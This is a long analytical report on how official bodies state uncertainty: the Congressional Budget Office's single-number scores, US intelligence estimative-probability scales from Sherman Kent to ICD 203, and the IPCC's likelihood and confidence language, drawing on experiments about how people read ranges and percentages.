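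The Congressional Budget Office has since written more about uncertainty in its scores, but has not added ranges. In 2017 it estimated that a bill to repeal part of the health care law would reduce deficits by $337 billion. It warned that the responses of states, employers and patients were hard to predict, but did not say how far off the figure might be. Manski reviewed an early draft of the 2025 primer, which describes six common sources of uncertainty, including vague legislative language, missing data and dependence on unpredictable events.

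One of the primer's examples is a railway safety bill that would have reimbursed communities for responding to spills of hazardous materials. CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or roughly $18.4 million a year. Most spills would probably cost less than the average, and the worst could cost several times more. Another example is a bill on medical care for Native Americans in custody. The Indian Health Service thought the wording could require it to provide significantly more care. CBO thought it would not, so it estimated no significant cost. A sentence explaining that disagreement is more useful to a legislator than a percentile.

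In its latest transparency report, CBO (2026) describes its estimates as the middle of a range of outcomes and promises that cost estimates will include a section on uncertainty "when applicable". It gives ranges more readily when it isn't scoring a bill. In October 2025 it modelled government shutdowns of four, six and eight weeks, and estimated a permanent output loss of between $7 billion and $14 billion.

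### Rules that need a yes or no

In a popular Washington story about why officials want one number, an economist supposedly gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski repeats the story but calls it "perhaps apocryphal" and doesn't identify the economist or the forecast. The story has no known first-hand source, so it isn't evidence of what Johnson said. The budget scholar Allen Schick did tell PBS (2009) that "Washington has no stomach for ranges", but his remark describes the demand without explaining it.

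The budget rules better explain the demand for one number. If they create that demand, the office should give single numbers where a rule depends on the answer and ranges more often where none does. It generally does, as the minimum wage report and the shutdown estimates show. Elmendorf's successor, Keith Hall, also said in *Testimony on Seven Things to Know About CBO's Analyses* (2018) that the office produces specific dollar amounts because the budget process relies on them.

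However, congressional rules can sometimes be applied without a point estimate. Elmendorf's letter gave a range for the second decade because some rules required information about it, and every value in that range was a reduction in the deficit. The rules also do not explain why the office omits the range when it gives a point estimate. Manski reads the Budget Act as allowing both. The shared scorekeeping guidelines can change if the two chambers' budget committees, the budget office and the White House's Office of Management and Budget all agree.

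### Distrust of officials

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to standard calculations when outsiders do not trust their judgement. An official who follows a fixed procedure can deny having made a personal choice. French state engineers had enough prestige to rely on their own discretion. Rival agencies and business interests challenged the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed stricter rules for weighing the costs and benefits of its projects.

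The budget office fits this account fairly well. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* explains that the office exists partly to give Congress an alternative to the executive branch's figures. Both parties use its scores because it has a reputation for impartiality, but it still comes under attack. The Congressional Record's *Congressional Budget Office* index for January 2026 lists a House resolution to remove its director, Phillip Swagel.

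But distrust explains the fixed procedure better than it explains the single figure, since a fixed procedure could also produce a range. Elmendorf's worry about selective quotation partly explains the single figure. When the parties distrust each other, a range gives each of them an official number to use against the other. A single score limits that, although it did not stop Holtz-Eakin from publishing a rival score.

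### The wish for an informative answer

People may also prefer exact answers because vague ones are useless. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster tested this in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) by asking people to choose between estimates after telling them the correct answer. In one example, the US government had spent $22.5 billion on education in a year. Most people preferred an estimate of $18–20 billion to one of $20–40 billion, although only the second range included the correct figure.

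That choice is sensible for someone who has to plan around a single figure. The narrow estimate misses the truth by $2.5 billion, whereas the middle of the wide one is $7.5 billion too high. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people give up some accuracy to get a more informative answer.

A legislator told that the health care bill could do anything from saving $500 billion to costing $700 billion would have reason to be annoyed. But the experiment compared one range with another, so it isn't evidence that people would prefer "$138 billion" alone to the same figure with a range of reasonable width, which is closer to what Manski proposes.

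### Advisers who want to sound sure

Advisers may supply single numbers because they expect clients to reward them for it. When Manski presented early work on ranges in 1988, the economist Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Some experiments support Hausman. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) cites earlier findings that people choose advisers who give more precise estimates and assume that confident people know more. Overconfident advisers do best when clients can't easily check their accuracy, as is normally the case with forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

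The same two researchers had already separated the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which covered 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Some advisers began with "I am not sure". Others spoke confidently but gave uncertain advice, such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win or a range for the points in a basketball game. People rated the unsure advisers lower, but not those who gave uncertain advice confidently. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes, however, that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

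The 2023 paper tested whether people act on such advice. In most of its 12 studies, which had 17,615 participants in total, people predicted the results of sports games and then saw a statistical model's forecast. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 combined points for two football teams. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

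Adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the model's forecast. The effect went in that direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though it was not always statistically significant. It did not depend on how good the advice was. An interval can therefore make a bad forecast slightly more persuasive, so a client's willingness to accept a range does not show that the range is sound.

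Trusting a source is different from following its advice. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments on trust, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some readers saw only a figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure might be somewhat higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was described in words. The budget office usually describes uncertainty in prose, which may therefore reduce trust in the office more than a range would. Prose also has the separate problem that people interpret probability words differently.

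These results conflict less than they seem to, because although Hausman's clients may well prefer an adviser who sounds sure, an adviser can sound sure while giving a range. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, suggest another reason for the disagreement. They asked 299 people to compare a financial adviser who predicted that an investment would grow to $6,000 with one who predicted $5,000 to $7,000. People tended to prefer the range if they thought the return depended on chance and the single figure if they thought it was knowable. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.43 for investments, contractors' bids and climate projections. If legislators think of a bill's cost as something a competent accountant could work out, they may take a range as a sign of incompetence. This is a guess, since the study did not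 involve legislators and a correlation does not establish the cause.

Few of the participants in these studies probably had much in common with a committee chair or a company director. Gaertig and Simmons recruited mostly American sports fans online and offered bonuses of a few dollars at most. Experiments on security professionals come closer to the people who use risk assessments. The setting differs even more than the people do, because the sports fans made a private choice that no rule constrained and faced no opponent who could quote the other end of the range.

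## Percentages in US intelligence estimates

Unlike the Congressional Budget Office, US intelligence analysts have no budget rules requiring them to give a single number, but presidents and generals act on their judgements. For more than seventy years, analysts have argued with their readers and one another over whether to express uncertainty in words or percentages.

### Kent's table of words and odds

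In March 1951 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that approved the estimates, what odds the board had in mind. Kent put the odds at about 65:35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds in favour of an attack ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

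In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent describes the remedy he worked out with Max Foster, a lawyer on the board. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels.

| Phrase | Chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
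| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted analysts not to modify it with words like "serious". The table had no phrase for a 15% chance, and Kent's note to readers put "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", at one in four instead of the table's 30%. These faults are small compared with the ambiguity of a phrase that one board member took to mean 20% and another 80%.

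Kent called the colleagues who resisted the table "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". One poet accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". The poets also argued that many readers were poets and would miss an exact meaning no matter how carefully the writer conveyed it. Kent admitted this and deplored it. After Foster left, Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

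Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, a vague phrase contributed to a much more harmful misunderstanding. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report expected people to read that as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

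Kent's essay also recounts first-hand how officials demanded answers the analysts could not give. If analysts wrote that something was impossible to estimate, their superiors would often ask, "Why can't you; what are you paid for, anyway?" Others flattered them, or threatened to take the question to people who knew less. In Kent's example, an official needs to know how many long-range missiles China will have in 1970 and what they will be able to do. The official wants a usable figure but does not expect the analysts to be "wholly accurate or very confident".

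The analysts usually gave in and supplied numbers, but they used ranges and called them "assumptions for planning." One set of tables showed how a country might divide nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts feared that these tables would be separated from their cautionary text, so they overprinted a warning in red against using them for any purpose without that text.

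### The Defense Intelligence Agency's experiment of 1976

By the 1970s some of the most demanding readers of intelligence estimates were complaining that analysts sounded too sure. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) uses declassified memos to trace their campaign for numbers that would show the uncertainty. Its main sponsor was Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who disliked vague phrases such as "hostilities possibly will". His aide Anthony Cordesman complained in 1975 that analysts failed to state the limits of their evidence, quantify uncertainty or "show a range of numbers".

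They found allies at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Daniel Graham, its director until the end of 1975, had worked under Kent and printed Kent's table inside the cover of the agency's estimates. Samuel Wilson, who took over in May 1976, recalled decades later that he and Graham both thought analysts could be more precise "if the weatherman could use numbers".

In January 1976 the agency began marking the judgements in some of its reports with a percentage and a letter. The percentage gave the probability that the judgement was right, and the letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low). A mark of 70% and C meant that the judgement was probably right but rested on weak sources.

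At the end of the trial the agency asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, which made them more confident in the information and made briefings based on it more credible. The letters drew "little enthusiasm". In July the agency started attaching percentages to all the major judgements in one of its main series of reports, and dropped the letters.

The readers liked the percentages but disliked the letters that qualified them. Without the letters, a 70% based on intercepted orders looked the same as a 70% based on one doubtful informant. The survey is limited evidence of what readers in general want, because five out of six people did not reply and Marchio does not report why the others disliked the letters. These readers did not reject uncertainty, since a percentage expresses it. But one of their reasons for liking percentages, that a figure makes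 a briefing more credible, is worrying because a figure can do this whether or not the analyst's figures are usually right. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote such reports, told Marchio that the agency did not consistently check whether they were.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for about two more years. Marchio found no document that establishes why it ended, but thinks the departure of its sponsors was among the most important reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had doubted that quantifying uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". Several analysts in the experiment feared that readers would see more precision in a percentage than the data, or an analyst's hunch, could justify. Mathis also blamed poor training.

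Demand for percentages was weaker than Ellsworth's memos suggested. A 1977 study for the CIA, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found little concern about words such as "probably", although the interviewees admitted that readers understood them differently. None mentioned the experiments with numbers as an example to follow. A White House budget office review the next year found Pentagon customers who praised the DIA's percentages, but they could manage without them. The percentages depended on a few interested officials and did not last long without them.

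### Seven bands and three undefined levels

For the rest of the century most estimates relied on words, with a few exceptions such as a 1983 estimate on the Soviet space programme that defined "very low" as less than 10%. In 2002 the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the error revived the argument. From about 2005, National Intelligence Estimates included a page explaining their language, which Marchio reprints.

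According to that page, "we cannot rule out" refers to an unlikely or remote event that deserves a mention because its consequences would be serious. An official who reads "we cannot rule out an attack" as a hint that an attack is fairly likely has misunderstood it. "Might" means that the analysts could not assess the likelihood at all, usually because they had too little information. The page ranked the stronger and weaker terms without giving percentages for them.

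*Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, is the current directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and applies to all US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts who express a likelihood to choose a term from one of two sets.

| First set | Second set | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
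| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

British assessors use a similar scale, the probability yardstick. A published scale helps only readers who consult it, because the same word can cover different ranges on different scales. A 58% chance is "likely" in the directive but "about even" in Kent's table. The directive's scale also goes no lower than 1%, so it has no terms to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. That matters little for most questions about foreign governments, but it is a serious limitation when estimating the risk of rare catastrophes.

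The DIA, which had tried percentages in 1976, rejected them in a memo to analysts issued three days after the directive. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes the memo's statement that the agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages". The memo's own system had 34 terms for probability.

The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. The rule grew out of complaints from senior readers, who could not tell what sentences containing both meant.

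According to a National Intelligence University paper written in about 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, the first version of the directive, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources, while some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. The 2015 version lists what confidence may be based on but still doesn't define the levels. The paper's four options are clearer guidance, a rebuilt system, a replacement or no change.

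The university's paper argues that likelihood and confidence are distinct but related, using two imaginary countries as an example. An analyst could plausibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it would be nonsensical to write with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty about something so unusual. However, someone who knows almost nothing about Sylvania can still call an invasion tomorrow very unlikely, since few countries invade a neighbour on any given day.

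Analysts can also use probability and confidence interchangeably when no definition separates them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues cite the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, which included a guide to probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely to be true or less well supported. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that both analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence.

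### The Abbottabad estimates of 2011

In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers were trying to work out whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Intelligence officers had reportedly found the compound by following a man they believed to be bin Laden's former courier. But it could have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse.

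Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use journalists' books to reconstruct the debate over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. At a meeting in March 2011, the leader of the CIA team hunting him put the chance at 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most estimates were about 80%, but some were as low as 40% or 30%. The lowest came from a "Red Team" told to challenge the evidence. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50-50.

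The advisers had broadly the same evidence. Morell explained that they differed because of their past experience, which in his case included the failure over Iraq's weapons. The president was therefore hearing several opinions about the same evidence, with little help in deciding how much weight to give each.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he should have received a single combined probability. If estimates of 40% and 80% are equally credible, the combined probability is 60%. This is the same as the chance of drawing a red marble from one of two urns picked at random, when 40% of the marbles in one are red and 80% in the other. Acting as though the probability were 50% gives the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one. If the higher estimate is twice as credible as the lower, the combined probability is 67%.

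The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above 50%. If the lowest figure is 30%, the average is 66%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also give less weight to the Red Team's estimate, because its task was to be sceptical. The 95% estimate might deserve less weight too, because some people thought the team leader who gave it had read the evidence too favourably.

The same reasoning supports taking the arithmetic mean of a lab's three risk models. It applies to the probability of a single event. Friedman and Zeckhauser do not extend it to quantities, such as the number of nuclear weapons a country has, for which analysts should report a range of values.

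Averaging also goes wrong when analysts have different evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but each discovery is a reason to raise the other analyst's estimate. If the two signs are independent, both when an attack is coming and when it isn't, combining them by Bayes' rule gives about 84%. A board should therefore find out whether two specialists have seen the same material before averaging their estimates.

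A president cannot tell from one number whether to act now or wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser would replace the usual confidence level with a statement of "responsiveness", meaning how far the estimate might move as new information arrives. They illustrate this with three versions of a 70% estimate.

| Prospects for the coming month | Where the estimate might stand at the end |
|---|---|
| No new information expected | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely |
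| Some new information | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) |
| Decisive information possible | 70% (one chance in two), 100% (35%) or 0% (15%) |

The possible estimates in each row must average 70%, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should already have raised it. "Low confidence" could describe all three rows, but the case for waiting differs greatly between them. In the first, a president willing to order a raid at 60% would gain nothing by waiting another month. In the last, waiting offers an even chance of learning the answer, which might justify the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave.

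The proposal is a clear improvement on a list of unexplained percentages, and it defines confidence in a way that bears directly on a decision. But it goes too far in leaving out the individual estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to decide how much weight each opinion deserves, because analysts know the evidence and one another better than a president does. Yet a president who heard only "69%" would not learn that one adviser was at 95%, or that the lowest figure came from people instructed to doubt. Analysts could have given the combined estimate first, then the separate ones and the reasons for them. In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman advised giving a weighted average and then stating clearly how much confidence people had in it.

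What Obama meant by 50-50 is also unclear. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes that he was estimating the odds, and stresses that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", which fits that reading. Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome can't show whether 50% or 69% was the better estimate.

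In a review of Friedman's book *War and Chance*, a CIA officer writing as Charles Heard (2019) accepts that presidents who ask for percentages should be ready to use them. But Heard finds the book's argument detached from the politics of real decisions, and warns that policymakers remember their own history in ways that favor them. Obama's complaints are therefore better evidence of his frustration with the discussion than of its effect on the decision.

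### How much accuracy verbal bands lose

The best argument against percentages is that nobody can judge world politics finely enough to distinguish 60% from 70%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this claim using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and a typical question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

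They measured accuracy with the Brier score, then rounded each forecast to the middle of a band and scored it again. If the extra detail had been noise, rounding would not have made the forecasts less accurate. The table shows how much rounding increased the error on average. The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
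|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like confidence levels | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Two bands, likely or unlikely | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |

Rounding removed some useful information even from untrained forecasters' estimates. The loss is large when estimates are rounded to two or three bands, which is roughly the precision readers get when analysts write "we assess" or give only a confidence level.

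The enormous percentage increases in error for superforecasters can mislead, because an error can grow many times over and still be small. Someone who gives 98% to an event that then happens has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 93%, the middle of the top band in the equal scale, raises the error to 0.0049, about twelve times as much, but both forecasts were very good. The directive's bands are narrower at the two ends, which avoids most of this added error, and superforecasters' median increase under them was only 1.7%.

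The study is therefore strong evidence against crude scales but only weak evidence against the directive's seven bands, because rounding to those bands reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. A better reason to add percentages is that people misread the words. Rounding to the middle of a band assumes that readers know the band. Kent's board did not, and laboratory tests of probability words suggest that other readers don't either. Verbal estimates therefore probably lose more accuracy than the table shows.

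Although the forecasters could have been more precise, about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five, so analysts who want to avoid false precision could round to the nearest 5% and still be clearer than if they wrote "likely". But the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, and every question had a checkable answer. The results can't justify the same precision about events decades away.

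### How officials read and write percentages

Another objection is that officials will trust a number too much and take risks they would otherwise avoid. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this objection on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three aid workers held by the Islamic State in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that the chance was 65%. They then rated their support for the operation, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

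The online participants were more cautious when they saw numbers, and their support was 0.45 points lower on average. Among the main group of 208 officials, the drop was only 0.10 points, small enough to be due to chance. The effect was large in a second group of 199 officials, who read only the hostage story. Their support for the raid averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

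Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers do not create an illusion of rigour that pushes officials into action. That seems right for these scenarios, but part of the caution may have come from how the experimenters converted words into numbers. They divided the probability scale into seven equal bands and gave each term the midpoint of its band, which makes "unlikely" about 35%. An earlier review of how people use such words, which they cite, put "unlikely" at 16%. A participant who read that civilian casualties were "unlikely" may therefore have assumed about half the risk given in the numerical version. If so, the numbers made officials more cautious by correcting a misreading, which is still a reason to use them.

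Using percentages made the people who produced the estimates less accurate. In the second experiment, participants judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. To compare the two groups, the experimenters converted the percentages to the same seven levels. Officials who used percentages had errors 14% larger than those who used phrases, and online participants had errors 11% larger. The gap was smaller under some other scoring methods but did not disappear.

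The cause was overconfidence, because people who could choose any percentage chose more extreme ones and were wrong too often. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the problem. Among those with above-median accuracy, there was no significant difference between percentages and phrases. An agency could therefore have its analysts estimate in words and print the matching range, or train them to estimate in percentages.

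*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), also by Friedman, suggests that training would help. It draws on more than 60,000 judgements by about 1,900 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), statements to which the officials gave a 90% chance were true only about 60% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Friedman could measure the overconfidence and the improvement because the officials gave numbers on questions with known answers. Mathis found that the DIA lacked this kind of check in the 1970s.

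## The climate panel's likelihood and confidence scales

Scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) often put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, which US intelligence analysts are not allowed to do. The IPCC is a United Nations body with 195 member countries. It summarises published research in the world's main reports on climate change and has become a model for similar bodies on AI. Government representatives approve each summary for policymakers line by line, so the wording has to satisfy both scientists and diplomats.

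### The 2010 guidance

According to *Annex A* (IPCC, 2010), the heads of the IPCC's three working groups called a meeting in July 2010 to make the panel's measures of uncertainty easier to tell apart. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the resulting rules.

Authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two judgements into a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high". No formula determines the level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same evidence and agreement. Authors report only the two judgements if the evidence is limited and agreement is low. They add a likelihood only if they can base it on statistics, model results or expert estimates.

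| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | The likelihood of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
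| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with the same condition |

The likelihood words have a defined scale.

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The climate panel's likelihood bands overlap, unlike those that US intelligence agencies use. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the estimate is 70% or 95%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full distribution to any of the words when there is enough information.

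Several of the rules make it harder to pass off ignorance as knowledge. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, and they have to explain in the chapter how they got from the evidence to the finding. The guidance also suggests that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Sherman Kent's board, by contrast, agreed on the phrase "a serious possibility" before its members compared odds.

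### How two studies became "likely"

In its 2013 report on the physical science, the panel found that greenhouse gases had contributed a warming "likely to be between 0.5°C and 1.3°C" from 1951 to 2010. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, traces this finding back to two studies that compared observed temperatures with the effects that climate models attribute to each cause. The basic equation is

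Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + v

Y is the observed change, and each X is the modelled effect of one cause, such as greenhouse gases. Each β measures how strongly that effect shows up in the observations, and v is the climate's natural variability.

Both studies gave a 90% range for the contribution of greenhouse gases. The panel took the narrowest range that covered both, 0.5–1.3°C after rounding to one decimal place. On the panel's scale, 90% would make that range "very likely". But the basic equation treats each X as known, although it comes from imperfect models. The two studies added a term for this error and estimated it in different ways, neither of them perfect. The panel therefore lowered the finding to "likely" to account for "residual sources of uncertainty". It did not state a confidence level, which under the guidance means that confidence was high or very high.

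The panel chose the lower figure of 66% by judgement, not calculation. It could have kept "very likely" and widened the range instead, but it would have had to choose the new end points by judgement too. The report explains the adjustment, so a reader who trusts the two studies can go back to 90%.

### Climate sensitivity with and without a best estimate

Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. A single value is convenient for anyone who has to estimate warming from emissions, and the panel has usually supplied one.

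| Report | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 3°C | 2–4.5°C |
| 2013 | none | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C |

In 2013 the panel gave no best estimate because the lines of evidence did not agree on one. Readers could still take the middle of the range, which remained 3°C, but the missing figure and the wider range showed them that the evidence had become less consistent since 2007. The panel could leave out a number more freely than the Congressional Budget Office can, because no budget ceiling or vote depended on it.

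The 2013 report also gave likelihoods for values well outside the range. A sensitivity below 1°C was "extremely unlikely" (an extra term for 0–5%) with high confidence, and one above 6°C was "very unlikely" (0–10%) with medium confidence. The panel therefore allowed a higher probability for the dangerous extreme than for the mild one, and was less confident in that judgement. This information is more useful than a best estimate to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall.

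### What confidence adds to a likelihood

A philosophical objection to the finding about 6°C is that "medium confidence" seems to add nothing if "very unlikely" already reflects everything the authors know. If it doesn't, readers do not know which probability to act on. The guidance does not resolve this. It calls for high or very high confidence when authors assign a likelihood to an event, but elsewhere seems to allow lower levels if they state them.

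For *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood (2020) interviewed IPCC authors and found that they were still confused about the distinctions between the scales ten years after the meeting meant to clarify them. Some regarded confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgement of how good the likelihood estimate was.

Dethier suggests a rule for keeping likelihood and confidence separate when a study leaves out some source of error. If the report's authors are fairly sure that including it would weaken the finding, they should lower the likelihood, as they did for greenhouse gases. If they can't tell which way it would push the result, they should leave the likelihood alone and lower the confidence. The rule is sensible, but Dethier expects that not every finding in the reports will fit it, because author teams treat the two scales differently.

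In another reply, the philosophers Bradley, Helgeson and Hill link confidence to the width of a range. The same evidence can support a wide range with high confidence or a narrow one with less. On this view, readers can use the confidence level to judge how far to rely on the range, and someone with a lot to lose can ask for a wider range.

Some members of the team behind the 2010 guidance have proposed replacing the confidence levels with descriptions of scientific understanding as limited, emerging, medium, divergent or robust. "Divergent" would be an improvement, because readers can't tell from "low confidence" whether the experts disagree or have hardly studied the question.

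Dethier also objects that the likelihood words have more than one meaning. The greenhouse gas studies used classical statistics, where a 90% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value nine times out of ten. The range for climate sensitivity came from Bayesian statistics, which update an initial probability as evidence comes in, so a 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value. The panel sometimes combines results from both. For human-caused warming in 2010–2019, it used a Bayesian range of 0.89–1.17°C, a classical range of 0.92–1.30°C and a third range of 0.94–1.22°C, and judged the warming "likely" to be 0.8–1.3°C.

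Dethier concludes that "likely" expresses only how well a claim fits the evidence, according to whichever method the authors thought best. A government should therefore be very careful about using 66% or 90% as a probability in a cost-benefit calculation. The words are still adequate for comparing how well the evidence supports different findings, which is what most readers need.

### How the authors use the scales

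*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the 2013 physical science report, 3,191 in total. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were in the low-to-medium range, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The most certain terms, such as "virtually certain", never exceeded 8% in the summaries or the main text of the chapters.

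Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this language "remarkably conservative" and contrast it with the overwhelming scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate. But the guidance lets authors state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts, with no qualifier, so a count of qualifiers leaves those findings out. The count is better evidence of how unsure the authors were about the findings they qualified than of how conservative their language was overall.

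Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors in 2018, during the panel's sixth round of assessments. Of the 346 who opened the survey, many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% followed the guidance on confidence "always" or "very frequently", compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But comments such as "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" suggest that the gap might be real, because the guidance may be harder to apply to the social sciences.

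The survey also tested whether authors applied the rules correctly. When evidence and agreement were both low, 88% assigned a confidence level, which goes against the guidance. The authors also gave a probability range for each of four combinations of terms, and Kause and colleagues checked whether each range fell inside the official band.

| Combination | Ranges inside the official band |
|---|---|
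| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

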